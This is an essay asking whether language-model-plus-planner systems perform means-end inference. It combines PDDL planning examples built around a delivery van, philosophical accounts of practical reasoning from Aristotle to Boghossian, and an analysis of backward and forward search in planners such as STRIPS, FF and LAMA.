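# Whether a language model that translates goals into solver input performs means-end inference

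## What happens when a language model hands a planning problem to a solver?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a present situation to a desired one. Its standard tool is the classical planner, a program that takes a formally stated problem and searches for a plan. Classical planners are a type of solver, a family of programs that also search for solutions to other kinds of formally stated problems. They are fast and reliable, but someone has to state the problem formally first, and most people cannot do that. Large language models can read ordinary language and write code, so in the early 2020s researchers began to connect them to solvers. The language model writes the formal problem, and the solver finds the plan.

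Such a system can take a request that names only a result and return a list of things to do, so somewhere it gets from an end to means. Means-end inference is the move from an end, and information about what would bring it about, to selecting a means because of both. If one person did the whole job, that person would clearly have made the inference. When two very different programs split the job, it is much less clear where the inference takes place, or whether it takes place in either program alone.

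### From a request to a plan

In a delivery problem small enough to follow by hand, a van is at a depot and a parcel at a shop must reach a home. A road joins each pair of places. The three kinds of action are driving the van along a road, loading a parcel at the van's location, and unloading a parcel at the van's location. The shortest plan has four steps: drive to the shop, load the parcel, drive to the home, and unload the parcel.

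Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, set out an early version of the pipeline. Applied to the van, it runs like this:

1. A user types a request in ordinary language: the van is at the depot, the parcel is at the shop, please get the parcel to my home.
2. The model, with one worked example of such a translation in its prompt, writes a specification of the problem in a formal notation.
3. A script passes the specification to a classical planner, which searches and returns a plan in the same notation.
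4. The model restates the plan in ordinary language, or the script sends the steps to a robot that carries them out.

Two parts of the job happen outside both the language model and the solver. A human expert writes down in advance which actions exist and how they work. Liu and colleagues also assume that the robot starts the pipeline at the right moment, so the model does not have to recognize that a request calls for a planner.

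Later systems also return information to the model. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a specification that the planner cannot read or solve goes back to the model with the error message, and the model revises it. A simulator then executes the plan, and its reports become input for the next round. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, gives the model planners as tools and returns their error reports, timing information and full response. "Hands over" therefore slightly oversimplifies some of these systems, because the specification may pass between model and solver several times before a usable plan appears.

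### What the solver receives

A classical planning problem has five parts, which Liu and colleagues write as a tuple ⟨*S*, *s*<sub>init</sub>, *S*<sub>G</sub>, *A*, *f*⟩. *S* is the finite set of states the world can be in. In the delivery example, a state specifies where the van is (three options) and where the parcel is (three places, or inside the van), which makes twelve states. The initial state *s*<sub>init</sub> has the van at the depot and the parcel at the shop. *S*<sub>G</sub> is the set of goal states, here the three in which the parcel is at the home, wherever the van is. *A* is the set of actions. The transition function *f* takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

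Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions holding in the state where it is taken.

The usual notation for all this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL specification comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of action with their preconditions and effects, and it stays the same for every delivery. Here is "load" as a domain file might define it:

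```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - parcel ?v - van ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (parcel-at ?p ?l) (van-at ?v ?l))
  :effect       (and (parcel-in ?p ?v)
                     (not (parcel-at ?p ?l))))
```

The terms with question marks are variables. Any parcel `?p` can go into any van `?v` if both are at the same place `?l`. Afterwards the parcel is in the van and no longer at that place. Without the last line, the parcel would be in the van and at the shop at once.

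The problem file describes one particular delivery:

```
(:objects van1 - van  parcel1 - parcel
          depot shop home - place)
(:init (van-at van1 depot) (parcel-at parcel1 shop)
       (road depot shop) (road shop depot)
       (road shop home)  (road home shop)
       (road depot home) (road home depot))
(:goal (parcel-at parcel1 home))
```

Any fact missing from the `:init` list counts as false. At the start, then, only two actions are possible: driving to the shop and driving to the home. Loading has to wait, because `(van-at van1 shop)` is not yet true. From these two files a planner can produce the following:

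```
(drive van1 depot shop)
(load parcel1 van1 shop)
(drive van1 shop home)
(unload parcel1 van1 home)
```

Neither file contains this sequence, but together they fully determine which sequences count as plans. Much of the disagreement about where the inference happens depends on which of these two facts people give more weight.

Many classical planners are guaranteed to be sound, meaning that every plan they return is correct, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if there is one (given enough time). But the guarantee applies only to the specification the planner receives, which may not match what the user wants. Suppose the model had written the goal as `(van-at van1 home)`. The planner would return a one-step plan, drive to the home, which achieves the written goal but not the user's. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translations into PDDL, distinguishes cruder errors from this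 kind, in which the planner can solve the file but its plan is for a different problem.

### Four divisions of labour

The model's contribution depends on how much of the specification it writes, which varies widely between systems. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of roughly 80 papers, sorts the field by whether the model writes the particular task, the domain, or both. Some systems in the first group have the model write only the goal. Another design replaces the solver altogether.

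**The model writes only the goal.** Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, gave variants of GPT-3.5 a ready-made domain and an English instruction, and asked for the goal in PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, compared six newer models on a similar task, using goals that video game testers had written informally. In the delivery example, the model contributes only one line, `(parcel-at parcel1 home)`, which can be close to transcription. But for "Set a table for two", an instruction that Xie and colleagues discuss, the model had to fill in the cups, plates and utensils itself, so part of translating the instruction was deciding what would satisfy the user.

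**The model writes the whole problem file.** *LLM+P* uses this arrangement, and so does *SokoBench*, where humans wrote and checked the domain file. In the van example, the model now has to write the objects, the starting positions and the roads as well as the goal. If it omits the road from the shop to the home, the planner still finds a plan, but the plan has five steps and sends the van back through the depot. The parcel still arrives, so a user who never sees the file may not notice the mistake.

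**The model writes the domain file too.** In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) asked the model for both files and supplied only an English description and the names and parameters of the available actions. Their more natural descriptions leave out facts that any human reader would fill in, such as that a hand is no longer empty once it has picked up a block. In the delivery example, the model now has to write that loading requires the van to be where the parcel is. If it omits that precondition, the planner will return a three-step plan that loads the parcel from across town while the van is still at the depot, drives straight to the home and unloads. So in this setup the model supplies the facts about what actions require and cause, and the solver depends entirely on those facts.

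**The model writes a program that produces plans.** In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a domain file and two sample problems, and asked for a Python function that takes any problem in the domain and returns a plan. They told it to implement "a simple strategy that does not use search". For deliveries, such a function could go through each parcel that is not yet at its destination and add steps to drive to it, load it, drive to its destination and unload it. No solver is involved. An interpreter executes the code step by step, adding no search, and the function returns the plan, whether there is one parcel or two hundred.

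The fourth case differs in kind from the other three. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by who does the searching. When a model writes a declarative program, such as a PDDL specification, it describes what a solution is, and a solver finds one. When it writes an imperative program, such as a Python function, it has to specify how to find a solution, so it must design the search itself or a method that avoids search.

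### Three candidates

Where, then, does the step from end to means take place? There are three candidates.

The means-end inference might take place in the solver. The four-step plan first appears explicitly in the solver's output, and the solver is the component that tests actions against the goal. Xie and colleagues describe the split similarly: "the LLM provides linguistic competence, while the planner provides structured reasoning."

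Means-end inference might take place in the model. Only the model handles the user's request, and in the third division it also supplies every fact about which action achieves what. In the fourth, it supplies the method, and the interpreter only executes it.

Means-end inference might instead take place only in the composite system made up of the model, the solver or interpreter, and the code that connects them. A planner cannot do anything with "please get the parcel to my home", and a model that stops after writing the specification has not selected any means. On this view, the inference requires the whole system, so it would be misleading to ask which part performs it.

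The research literature does not decide between these readings, and two surveys classify the same system in opposite ways. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) classifies the model as an external component that serves as an interface between ordinary language and a symbolic planner. *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) classifies the planner as an external module that enhances the model. Both classifications refer to *LLM+P*. Probably nobody meant them as claims about where inference happens, but they show how easily the same diagram can be read either way.

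A correct plan doesn't show which component did the planning, because different processes can produce the same four-line plan. A validator that examines only the output will pass all three of the following cases. In the first, the model writes the two files without considering the order of the steps, and the planner finds the order by search. In the second, a reasoning model, which writes a long text (its reasoning trace) before its final output, works out in the trace that the van should go to the shop first. It still writes the files, and the planner finds the same plan again. In the third, the model works out the plan in its trace and then writes a Python program that only prints it.

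Amonkar and colleagues looked at programs that reasoning models had written for scheduling, logic and block-stacking problems, and found that some only printed an answer from the reasoning trace. All 26 of these programs whose answer was correct passed the output check, as programs that computed the answer would have. Most evaluations are not designed to detect programs that only print an answer. Huang and Zhang, for example, validate only the final plan, because there may be more than one good way to formalize a problem.

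In 2023, language models were so poor at planning that if a correct plan came out, one could infer that the solver had found it. That inference no longer holds, at least for the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on newly generated PDDL problems, having them write the plans directly, without tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. GPT-3.5, the family that Xie and colleagues had used, solved none. A strong model that hands a problem to a solver may therefore have found the plan itself, though its ability to do so doesn't show that it did in a given case.

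Failures don't show which component performed the inference either. When the van loads a parcel from across town, the solver has correctly derived the plan from a faulty premise, and a five-step detour through the depot may come from a road missing in its input rather than a weak search. To assign the inference to a component, we need to know how the system produced the plan and what makes a process count as means-end inference.

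## What does it take to perform means-end inference?

Philosophers have long argued about what makes something an inference, nearly always with people in mind. Suppose a courier wants to get a parcel to a customer's home, knows the parcel is at the shop, and drives to the shop because of both. She has clearly made a means-end inference, but philosophers disagree about which features of the episode made it one. Their disagreement matters for anything that has only some of those features.

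### Ends, premises and actions

The earliest account in this report is Aristotle's, in chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*. Philosophers call his examples practical syllogisms. As in an ordinary syllogism, two premises lead to a conclusion, but the conclusion is an action. In one example, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he makes a coat. One premise concerns what is good, and the other concerns what is possible.

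Aristotle also describes what happens when the end is several steps away. To have a coat, the man must first have B, and to have B he must first have A, so he begins with A. He reasons backwards from the end to the first thing he can do, then carries out the steps in forward order. Means-ends analysis, an early AI search method, later worked backwards in much the same way. The courier can likewise reason that to unload the parcel at the home, she must have it in the van, so she must first load it at the shop. The van must be at the shop for that, so she starts by driving there.

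Aristotle's examples of means-end inference don't involve much reflection. A person who thinks that walking is good for man does not stop to think that he is a man, and in the simplest case a creature has an appetite for drink, perceives something to drink, and drinks it. *Practical Syllogism in Context* reads the whole chapter as natural philosophy about how animals come to move, and denies that the conclusion follows by logical necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *De Motu Animalium* similarly describes a bodily process: when an animal perceives something good or bad for it, heating or cooling in its body leads it to pursue or avoid the thing. So it would be a stretch to cite Aristotle for the view that only a reflective thinker can get from an end to a means.

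G. E. M. Anscombe revived the practical syllogism in her book *Intention* (1957). *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) reconstructs her view there as the claim that practical reasoning differs in form from reasoning towards a truth. Practical reasoning ends in an action, and its premises show what use the action is. In one of her examples, someone reasons, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there." She leaves out "I want a Jersey cow" on purpose, because she thinks that the wanting is not a premise. The reasoner's end determines what the premises are for, so someone who wanted to run the farm into the ground could accept the same premise and stay away from Hereford.

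Facts about what someone wants can still be premises. In a case that Anscombe credits to Anselm Müller, a woman consults a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. She reasons from the fact that she has this desire, but her end in acting is to get rid of the trouble. Having an end is therefore different from having the information that someone, even oneself, has it. A dispatcher can know that a customer wants a parcel without having its delivery as an end of her own. Likewise, a request typed into a computer gives the system at least the information that a user wants something, but this leaves open whether anything in the system has that end.

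Anscombe later gave up the idea that practical and theoretical inference differ in form. In a 1974 essay, she held that the premises and their logical relations are the same in both, and that the difference lies in how people use them. Suppose that plants grow spectacularly when they feed on certain substances, and that they will feed on those substances if the soil contains them. A grower who wants spectacular growth reasons back to putting the substances in the soil, while an observer who finds them there reasons forward to a prediction. Small compares this to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in either direction. Facts about vans and parcels can likewise be used to choose a route or to predict where a parcel will end up.

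A person may be able to perform means-end inference without going through the steps. Anscombe thought it would be "quite absurd" to read Aristotle's models as descriptions of actual mental processes in general. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, and pumps to fill a cistern with poisoned water that will kill the people in the house. He needn't have recited any of this to himself, but he must know, without having to observe himself, what he is doing each thing for. If she is right, the absence of a visible chain of reasoning doesn't show that there was no means-end inference.

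### Does the end have to settle the means?

An end can usually be achieved by several means. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man over sixty believes that vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripe is full of it, so he eats some tripe. He could have taken a pill instead. Similarly, the courier can reach the shop by the direct road or by way of the customer's home, and her end doesn't rule out the longer route.

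Some philosophers doubt that a choice like this can be the conclusion of an inference. Joseph Raz holds that relying on the premises of a valid argument while refusing its conclusion always involves some defect, yet the man who leaves the tripe and takes a pill has made no mistake. Small answers that this treats a feature of deduction as a feature of all reasoning. He also points out that a necessary step is not worth much unless it is part of something that would achieve the end. You can't drive to work without starting the engine, for example, but there is no point in starting it if the garage door won't open.

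For planning, Small's answer seems right. Usually, each of several plans would be sufficient to reach the goal, and if choosing one of them didn't count as means-end inference, most human planning wouldn't count either.

But sufficiency alone is too permissive a test. Anthony Kenny proposed a logic for practical reasoning in which, roughly, a person may infer from an end anything whose achievement would guarantee it. Anscombe objected that this also lets a person infer from an end that same end plus an arbitrary extra. In the delivery problem, a plan that unloads the parcel at the home and then drives the van back to the depot is valid, since the goal mentions only the parcel. But the last drive is not a means to the goal, because it contributes nothing to it. So a valid plan can contain steps that nobody could have inferred as means to its goal, and producing a valid plan is not quite the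 same as working out means.

### From one intention to another

Anscombe and Aristotle hold that practical inference ends in action. But suppose a courier decides to drive to the shop, then finds that someone has stolen the van. She seems to have finished reasoning before she found out, even though she never drove there. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, avoids this problem by treating instrumental reasoning as deriving an intention to take a means from an intention to achieve an end.

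Small gives the rule that Broome set out for this in a book of 2013. In slightly simplified form:

- You intend that *e*.
- You believe that *m* is a means implied by *e*: if *m* were not so, *e* would not be so, because *m* is not so.
- You believe that *m* is up to you: if you did not intend *m*, it would not be so, because you did not intend it.
- So you intend that *m*.

The word "because" in the second line excludes conditions that always accompany the goal but don't help bring it about. Suppose the customer's dog barks whenever a courier comes to the door. If the dog hasn't barked, there has been no delivery, but making the dog bark wouldn't get a parcel delivered, because the courier's arrival causes both the barking and the delivery. The rule covers only necessary means, however. "Get the van to the shop" qualifies, since the parcel cannot travel without the van. "Take the direct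 road" does not, so the rule would need to be extended to cover ordinary route planning.

A rule alone doesn't explain why following it is reasoning, because one intention might simply cause another. Broome answers that following a rule means acting on a disposition both to act in a certain way and to have that act seem right to you relative to the rule. Seeming right need not be a feeling, but it includes being ready to change your mind if a check came out badly. Someone who answers "54" to nine times six can check by taking 6 from 60, and would drop the answer if the two didn't match, whereas someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, objects to all rule-following accounts, arguing that reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence and that following a rule doesn't seem to guarantee this.

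Michael Bratman also treats means-end reasoning as a passage from intention to intention, but he places it within planning over time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he starts from the observation that people settle on plans long before they settle the details. The courier may decide in the morning to deliver the parcel that afternoon and leave the route for later. Her partial plan will fail unless she fills in the means in time. It also rules out conflicting options, such as lending the van to a colleague at three o'clock. For Bratman, means-end reasoning is how agents fill in partial plans. On this account, an end is something the agent stays committed to over time, and a means, once chosen, becomes a fixed point for her further planning.

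William Ratoff thinks that means-end inference requires no distinctively practical attitude (*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, 2023). On his view, a person deciding what to do is predicting what she will do. She predicts that she will try to bring about some outcome, then infers which of her own actions would most likely cause it. The resulting belief about what she will do is her intention. Ratoff admits that this will look highly revisionary. But even he can't treat every prediction about oneself as a reason to act. Evidence that you will offend your host, for example, is no reason to offend him. Only evidence that you will do something as a means to one of your ends gives you an instrumental reason to do it, and only if the evidence leads to the action in the right kind of way. So Ratoff, too, must distinguish believing that an action would work from having settled on doing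 it.

Reasoning can also occur without that difference. Wright (2012), writing about theoretical inference, suggests separating inference from coming to a conclusion. People infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think false, to see what follows. Similarly, the courier can work out how she would deliver a parcel to the far side of town without intending to go. If Wright's point carries over to practical inference, she has inferred something. Anscombe would have called her reasoning an idle, classroom syllogism, because the courier wasn't using its premises to get anything done.

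### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian gives the most demanding account in *What is inference?* (2012). The paper is about inference between beliefs, such as concluding that the streets are wet from the premises that it rained last night and that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. It explicitly leaves practical reasoning aside. Its central claim, which Boghossian calls the taking condition, is that to infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and must draw it because she takes them to.

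Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, motivates this requirement with the example of a depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the man isn't inferring anything. On Boghossian's diagnosis, this is because he does not take the first thought to support the second. The fact that the first thought doesn't support the second can't be the explanation, because people also make bad inferences, in which the premises don't support the conclusion.

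Boghossian also argues that "so" and "therefore", which people use to mark inferences, seem to express that they take the premises to support the conclusion. He adds that no ordinary person can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though it follows from them, because they can't see that the axioms support it. On Boghossian's view, a creature hard-wired to go from the axioms to the theorem every time would still not be inferring.

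He also cites Ulf Hlobil's observation that it sounds self-defeating to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference." The taking condition would explain why, since the speaker first treats the rain as supporting the conclusion and then denies that it does. But Hlobil himself (2014, *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*) thinks that a theory of inference has to explain this oddity and should not also have to satisfy the taking condition.

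The best-known difficulty for the condition goes back to Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has two premises from a proof in Euclid, A and B, and wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the claim that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that claim too, and writes it down as C. The Tortoise accepts C and asks why he should now accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he has to write that down as well, as D. Months later he is still writing, and has recorded over a thousand steps without reaching the conclusion.

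If taking is one more belief, the same problem arises for the courier. She believes that the parcel is at the shop and that this supports driving there. To get from these two beliefs to the intention to drive there, it seems she must also take them together to support that intention, and so on without end.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, splits the problem in two. The first question is how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion without already having inferred that they do. He answers that in basic cases she just sees that they do, by a kind of intellectual intuition. The second question is how the taking then leads her to the conclusion without a further inference. His example is a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her intention is general and conditional,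 but it guides her strokes directly, without her reasoning from it while the ball is in the air. Broome's solution is related. He thinks some rule-following has to be blind, meaning that it rests on a disposition and not on further reasoning or a belief about what the rule requires. In theoretical reasoning we can treat the disposition itself as the taking.

I think these replies stop the regress only by making taking less like a thought. If a state can guide a transition without any inference in between, perhaps a rule built into a system's workings could do the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this approach in *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between language-like mental representations, guided by a rule in the cognitive architecture, and that such a transition is enough for implicit taking.

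Boghossian would not accept that. He allows that taking can be tacit, which he needs to explain quick, everyday inferences in which nobody notices any taking. But he compares tacit taking to using a phone whose instructions you once learned. You no longer think about the instructions, yet when something goes wrong you try to recall the rule and put it into words. Someone whose transitions are merely wired in may have no rule to recall, and has never approved the step.

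Applying the taking condition to means and ends raises a separate problem, which Broome poses by asking what would support what. The proposition that the parcel reaches the home does not support the proposition that the courier drives to the shop, at least not in a way that would make her transition reasoning. She might instead take one intention to support the other, but the taking condition concerns what a thinker believes, not her states of believing it. In a workable practical version, which can borrow from Anscombe, the courier takes the premises to show that driving to the shop would serve her end, and she chooses to drive there partly for that reason. The list below uses this version.

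### Getting by with less

A functional account requires none of this, only that a process selects a means because of a represented end and represented information about what causes what. The end and the causal information are represented if some internal state stands for the result and others stand for what would bring it about. The selection must depend on both, so the process should select a different means if its end changes or it receives information that a road has closed, provided the change matters to the choice.

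Boghossian reports Hilary Kornblith's comparison of a frog with a piping plover. The frog flicks out its tongue at a piece of birdshot rolling past as if it were a fly, and does the same for every piece that follows. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because its representations interact on the basis of their content. For means-end inference, we would also want to know whether the plover represents the safety of its nest as an end or has only learned when to fake the injury.

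The depressive is Boghossian's counterexample here as well, since his thoughts also interact on the basis of their content. The example works against the bare appeal to content, but less well against the functional account of means and ends, because his gloomy transition doesn't use any information about what leads to what. A harder case would be a courier with so many associations that every familiar combination of errand and circumstances brought the right first move to mind. Her move would change if the errand did. A functionalist has to look at how she arrives at the move to say why this isn't derivation. A general rule about vans and parcels also covers combinations she has never met, while a stock of associations covers only so many. New cases are therefore better evidence than familiar ones, though I doubt there is a sharp line between rules and associations, and learning can presumably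 produce things in between.

Another reason Boghossian excludes machines is that his notion of inference requires that we can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. With machines, he says, we hold at most the designers, builders or users responsible. He acknowledges that he is stipulating this notion, and that people may well mean content-sensitive transitions when they speak of inference in animals, visual systems and machines. If inference required responsibility, and if he is right about machines, then neither a language model nor a planner would infer anything, however they worked. His notion may be right for epistemology, but it is too coarse to distinguish what each part of a system does, so the list below includes taking but not responsibility.

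Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the most permissive view. Taking the stance towards something means predicting its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. People do this with chess programs when they assume that the program wants to win and will find a strong move, and their predictions are often good. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires. His view doesn't require any particular inner state to represent the end or any particular inner step to lead to the means.

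This makes the stance easy to apply but not much help in locating an inference. We would predict the same behavior from two programs that produced the same plans in all circumstances, even if one computed each plan and the other looked it up. Dennett might not have minded, since he doubted that there is always a deeper fact about belief that the stance leaves out.

### Five conditions

The accounts overlap enough to yield a common list. For something to perform means-end inference in the fullest sense, five conditions must hold:

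1. **End.** It holds some result as an aim. Information that somebody wants the result is not enough.
2. **Means-end premises.** It has information about what would bring the result about.
3. **Derivation.** It gets the means from the end and the premises, so that a relevant change in either would change what it arrives at.
4. **Adoption.** It treats the means as something to do, by doing it, intending it or planning around it, and not only as a correct answer about what would work.
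5. **Taking.** It takes the premises to show that the means would serve the end, and selects the means partly for that reason.

The accounts differ over which of these they require, and over what satisfies them:

| Account | End | Means-end premises | Derivation | Adoption | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Something wanted or needed | Yes, though often unspoken | Yes | An action | Not required |
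| Anscombe | An objective, not a premise | Yes | Yes, but not necessarily as a train of thought | An action | No separate act, but the agent knows what the action is for |
| Broome | An intention | Beliefs | By following a rule | An intention | Not required; the step must seem right |
| Bratman | A prior intention, often a partial plan | Beliefs | Yes | An intention that fits the plan | No separate condition |
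| Boghossian, extended to means | An intention | Beliefs | Yes | An intention | Required, if only tacitly |
| Functional account | A represented result | Represented causal information | Yes | Only the selection of a means | Not required, or implicit in the process |
| Dennett | Attributed | Attributed | No particular process | Behavior that fits the attribution | Not required |

All of these accounts except Dennett's require derivation in some form. Most of the disagreement is about adoption, taking, and how much holding an end requires.

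On an ordinary day, the courier meets all five conditions. Her end is to get the parcel to the customer's home. She knows where the parcel is, which roads exist, and that she can load a parcel only if the van is where the parcel is. She works backwards from the delivery and concludes that she should drive to the shop. If a colleague had told her that the parcel was already at the depot, she would have reached a different conclusion. She then sets off. If asked why she is heading for the shop, she can say that the parcel is there and she has to pick it up before she can deliver it.

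Small changes to the story remove one condition or another. If she worked out the same route as a training exercise, she would have derived it without adopting it or having the delivery as an end. If she followed a list of stops from a dispatcher, she would have adopted a means that somebody else derived. If she drove to the shop first out of ten years' habit, without thinking about where the parcel was, she might end up in the right place without deriving anything.

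The oddest variation leaves out only the taking. The idea of driving to the shop comes to her, and she would have had a different idea if the parcel had been somewhere else or the customer had wanted something else. She acts on the idea without knowing, even tacitly, what going to the shop has to do with the parcel. A functionalist can still say that something in her has made a means-end inference, but Boghossian would say that she herself has not made one.

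## Does the solver itself perform means-end inference?

Most current planners search forward from the initial state toward the goal, so it is not obvious that they infer a means from an end. This is the opposite direction from means-ends analysis, one of the oldest search methods in AI, whose name suggests that solvers perform means-end inference.

### Working backwards from the goal

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed means-ends analysis in the late 1950s for their General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to solve problems roughly as people do. GPS compares the current situation with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks for an action, called an operator, that would reduce the difference. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, GPS makes achieving them a subgoal and works on it in the same way.

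About a decade later, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute adopted this strategy for STRIPS, the planner for their mobile robot, Shakey. STRIPS represents a situation as a set of logical sentences and uses a theorem prover to test whether the goal follows from them (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). If the proof fails, the unfinished proof serves as the difference. An operator is relevant if the sentences it would make true allow the proof to continue, and its preconditions become the next subgoal.

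In the delivery problem, a search that works strictly backwards can run like this:

1. The parcel has to be at the home. Only unloading it there makes that true.
2. Unloading requires the van to be at the home with the parcel inside. Driving over from the shop achieves this if the parcel is already in the van.
3. So the parcel has to be in the van at the shop. Loading it there achieves this if the van and the parcel are both at the shop.
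4. The parcel is there already. The van can drive there from the depot, which is where it starts.

These four actions, read from the bottom up, are the plan. The search chooses each action because of what it makes possible, much as Aristotle's man works back from needing a coat to the first thing he has to do. It is still a search because the van at step 2 could also have come from the depot, and the planner may have to explore that branch too.

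STRIPS mixes the two directions. Once the preconditions of a relevant operator hold, it applies the operator and continues from the resulting situation, which can add unnecessary steps to the plan. Suppose it works on the van's position before the parcel's. It drives the van to the home, but the parcel is still at the shop, so it drives to the shop, loads the parcel, drives to the home again and unloads. This five-step plan works, but its first step is useless. The relevance test considers what an operator adds to the situation but ignores what it deletes. For that reason, Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call the test "only a heuristic".

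### Searching forwards

The simplest alternative is to apply every possible action to the initial state, then every possible action to each result, and so on until the goal holds. Fikes and Nilsson considered this for STRIPS and rejected it, because they expected the number of situations to become unmanageable. For one parcel it is easy:

| Steps | New states reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | Van at the depot, parcel at the shop |
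| 1 | Van at the shop, or van at the home, with the parcel still at the shop |
| 2 | Van at the shop with the parcel inside |
| 3 | Van at the depot, or van at the home, with the parcel inside |
| 4 | Parcel unloaded at the depot, or parcel unloaded at the home |

This is breadth-first search. It reaches the goal at depth four after generating eight of the twelve states. The planner uses the goal only to check each new state and otherwise searches as it would for any other goal, so it also explores a branch where the van takes the parcel back to the depot and leaves it there.

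With ten parcels, the same three places give 3 × 4<sup>10</sup> states, more than three million. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a planner of this kind that won the classical track of the 2004 planning competition. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a successor built on it, which won its track in 2008.

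One common way to get an estimate is to pretend that actions never undo anything. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, write an action *o* as its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and then empty the last list:

(pre(*o*), add(*o*), del(*o*)) → (pre(*o*), add(*o*), ∅)

The planner solves this relaxed problem from the state it is evaluating, and its estimate is the number of actions in the solution. In the relaxed delivery problem, driving to the shop doesn't remove the van from the depot, so the van counts as being everywhere it has been. From the initial state, the solution is to drive from the depot to the shop, drive from the depot to the home, load at the shop and unload at the home. The estimate is 4, which happens to be the true distance to the goal, although both drives start at the depot.

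FF finds the relaxed solution in two passes. It first works forwards, collecting everything that could become true after one step, two steps and so on, until the goal appears. Then it works backwards, selecting an action that adds the goal, turning that action's preconditions into goals for the step before, and repeating this until it reaches the current state. So a planner that searches forwards can perform something very like means-ends analysis at every state it evaluates, though only for a simplified version of the world. The relaxed solution need not be the shortest, because finding the shortest is NP-hard, as *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains, so there is little hope of doing it quickly in general.

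The simplification can make the estimate too low. If the van drives to the home first, the estimate drops to 3: drive to the shop, load, and unload at the home, where the heuristic still counts the van as present. The true distance is 4, because the van has to drive back. Driving to the shop first also gives an estimate of 3, which is correct. The heuristic therefore gives the same estimate for the useless first move as for the useful one, and a planner that relies on it alone may return the same five-step plan as STRIPS. In both cases the mistake comes from ignoring what actions delete.

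Other heuristics do better here. Helmert's heuristic for Fast Downward treats the van's location and the parcel's location as two variables and accounts for how changes in the parcel's location depend on where the van is. It gives 4 after the drive to the home and 3 after the drive to the shop. LAMA combines a version of FF's estimate with a count of landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every plan. "Van at the shop" and "parcel in the van" are both landmarks in the delivery problem. LAMA also looks for sensible orders in which to achieve landmarks. In Richter and Westphal's example, a truck could drive to the airport before fetching a box, but it would then have to return to the airport, so they call it "reasonable" to load the box first. By the same reasoning, the van should go to the shop before the home.

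Landmarks resemble the necessary means in Broome's rule, but they don't have to meet its "because" condition. Suppose that, in the domain file, unloading a parcel at the home makes the dog bark. The barking would be a landmark by definition, since it happens in every plan, even though it doesn't help deliver the parcel.

### Does the direction matter?

Backward search contains steps that are easy to read as "E is the goal, M would bring about E, so M". Breadth-first search contains no such step for any single action. It tries every available drive, so it doesn't pick the drive to the shop as a way of getting the parcel home.

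The solver does make one selection for the sake of the goal, though. From the sequences it has built, it returns one because that sequence ends with the parcel at the home. Similarly, someone who traces paths through a printed maze until one reaches the exit, and then follows that path, has chosen a means to her end, even if she traced the paths in no sensible order. The solver moves from end to means only once, when it selects a whole plan after searching.

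This is enough for derivation, because the plan depends on both the goal and the premises. If the goal were to get the parcel to the depot, or the road from the shop to the home were missing, breadth-first search would return a different plan. A table of stored answers could do the same for this one map, but a general planner also handles domains invented after it was written. Hoffmann and Nebel admit that tuning FF on familiar test problems biased it towards those problems, but this affects how quickly FF finds plans elsewhere more than whether it derives them from the file.

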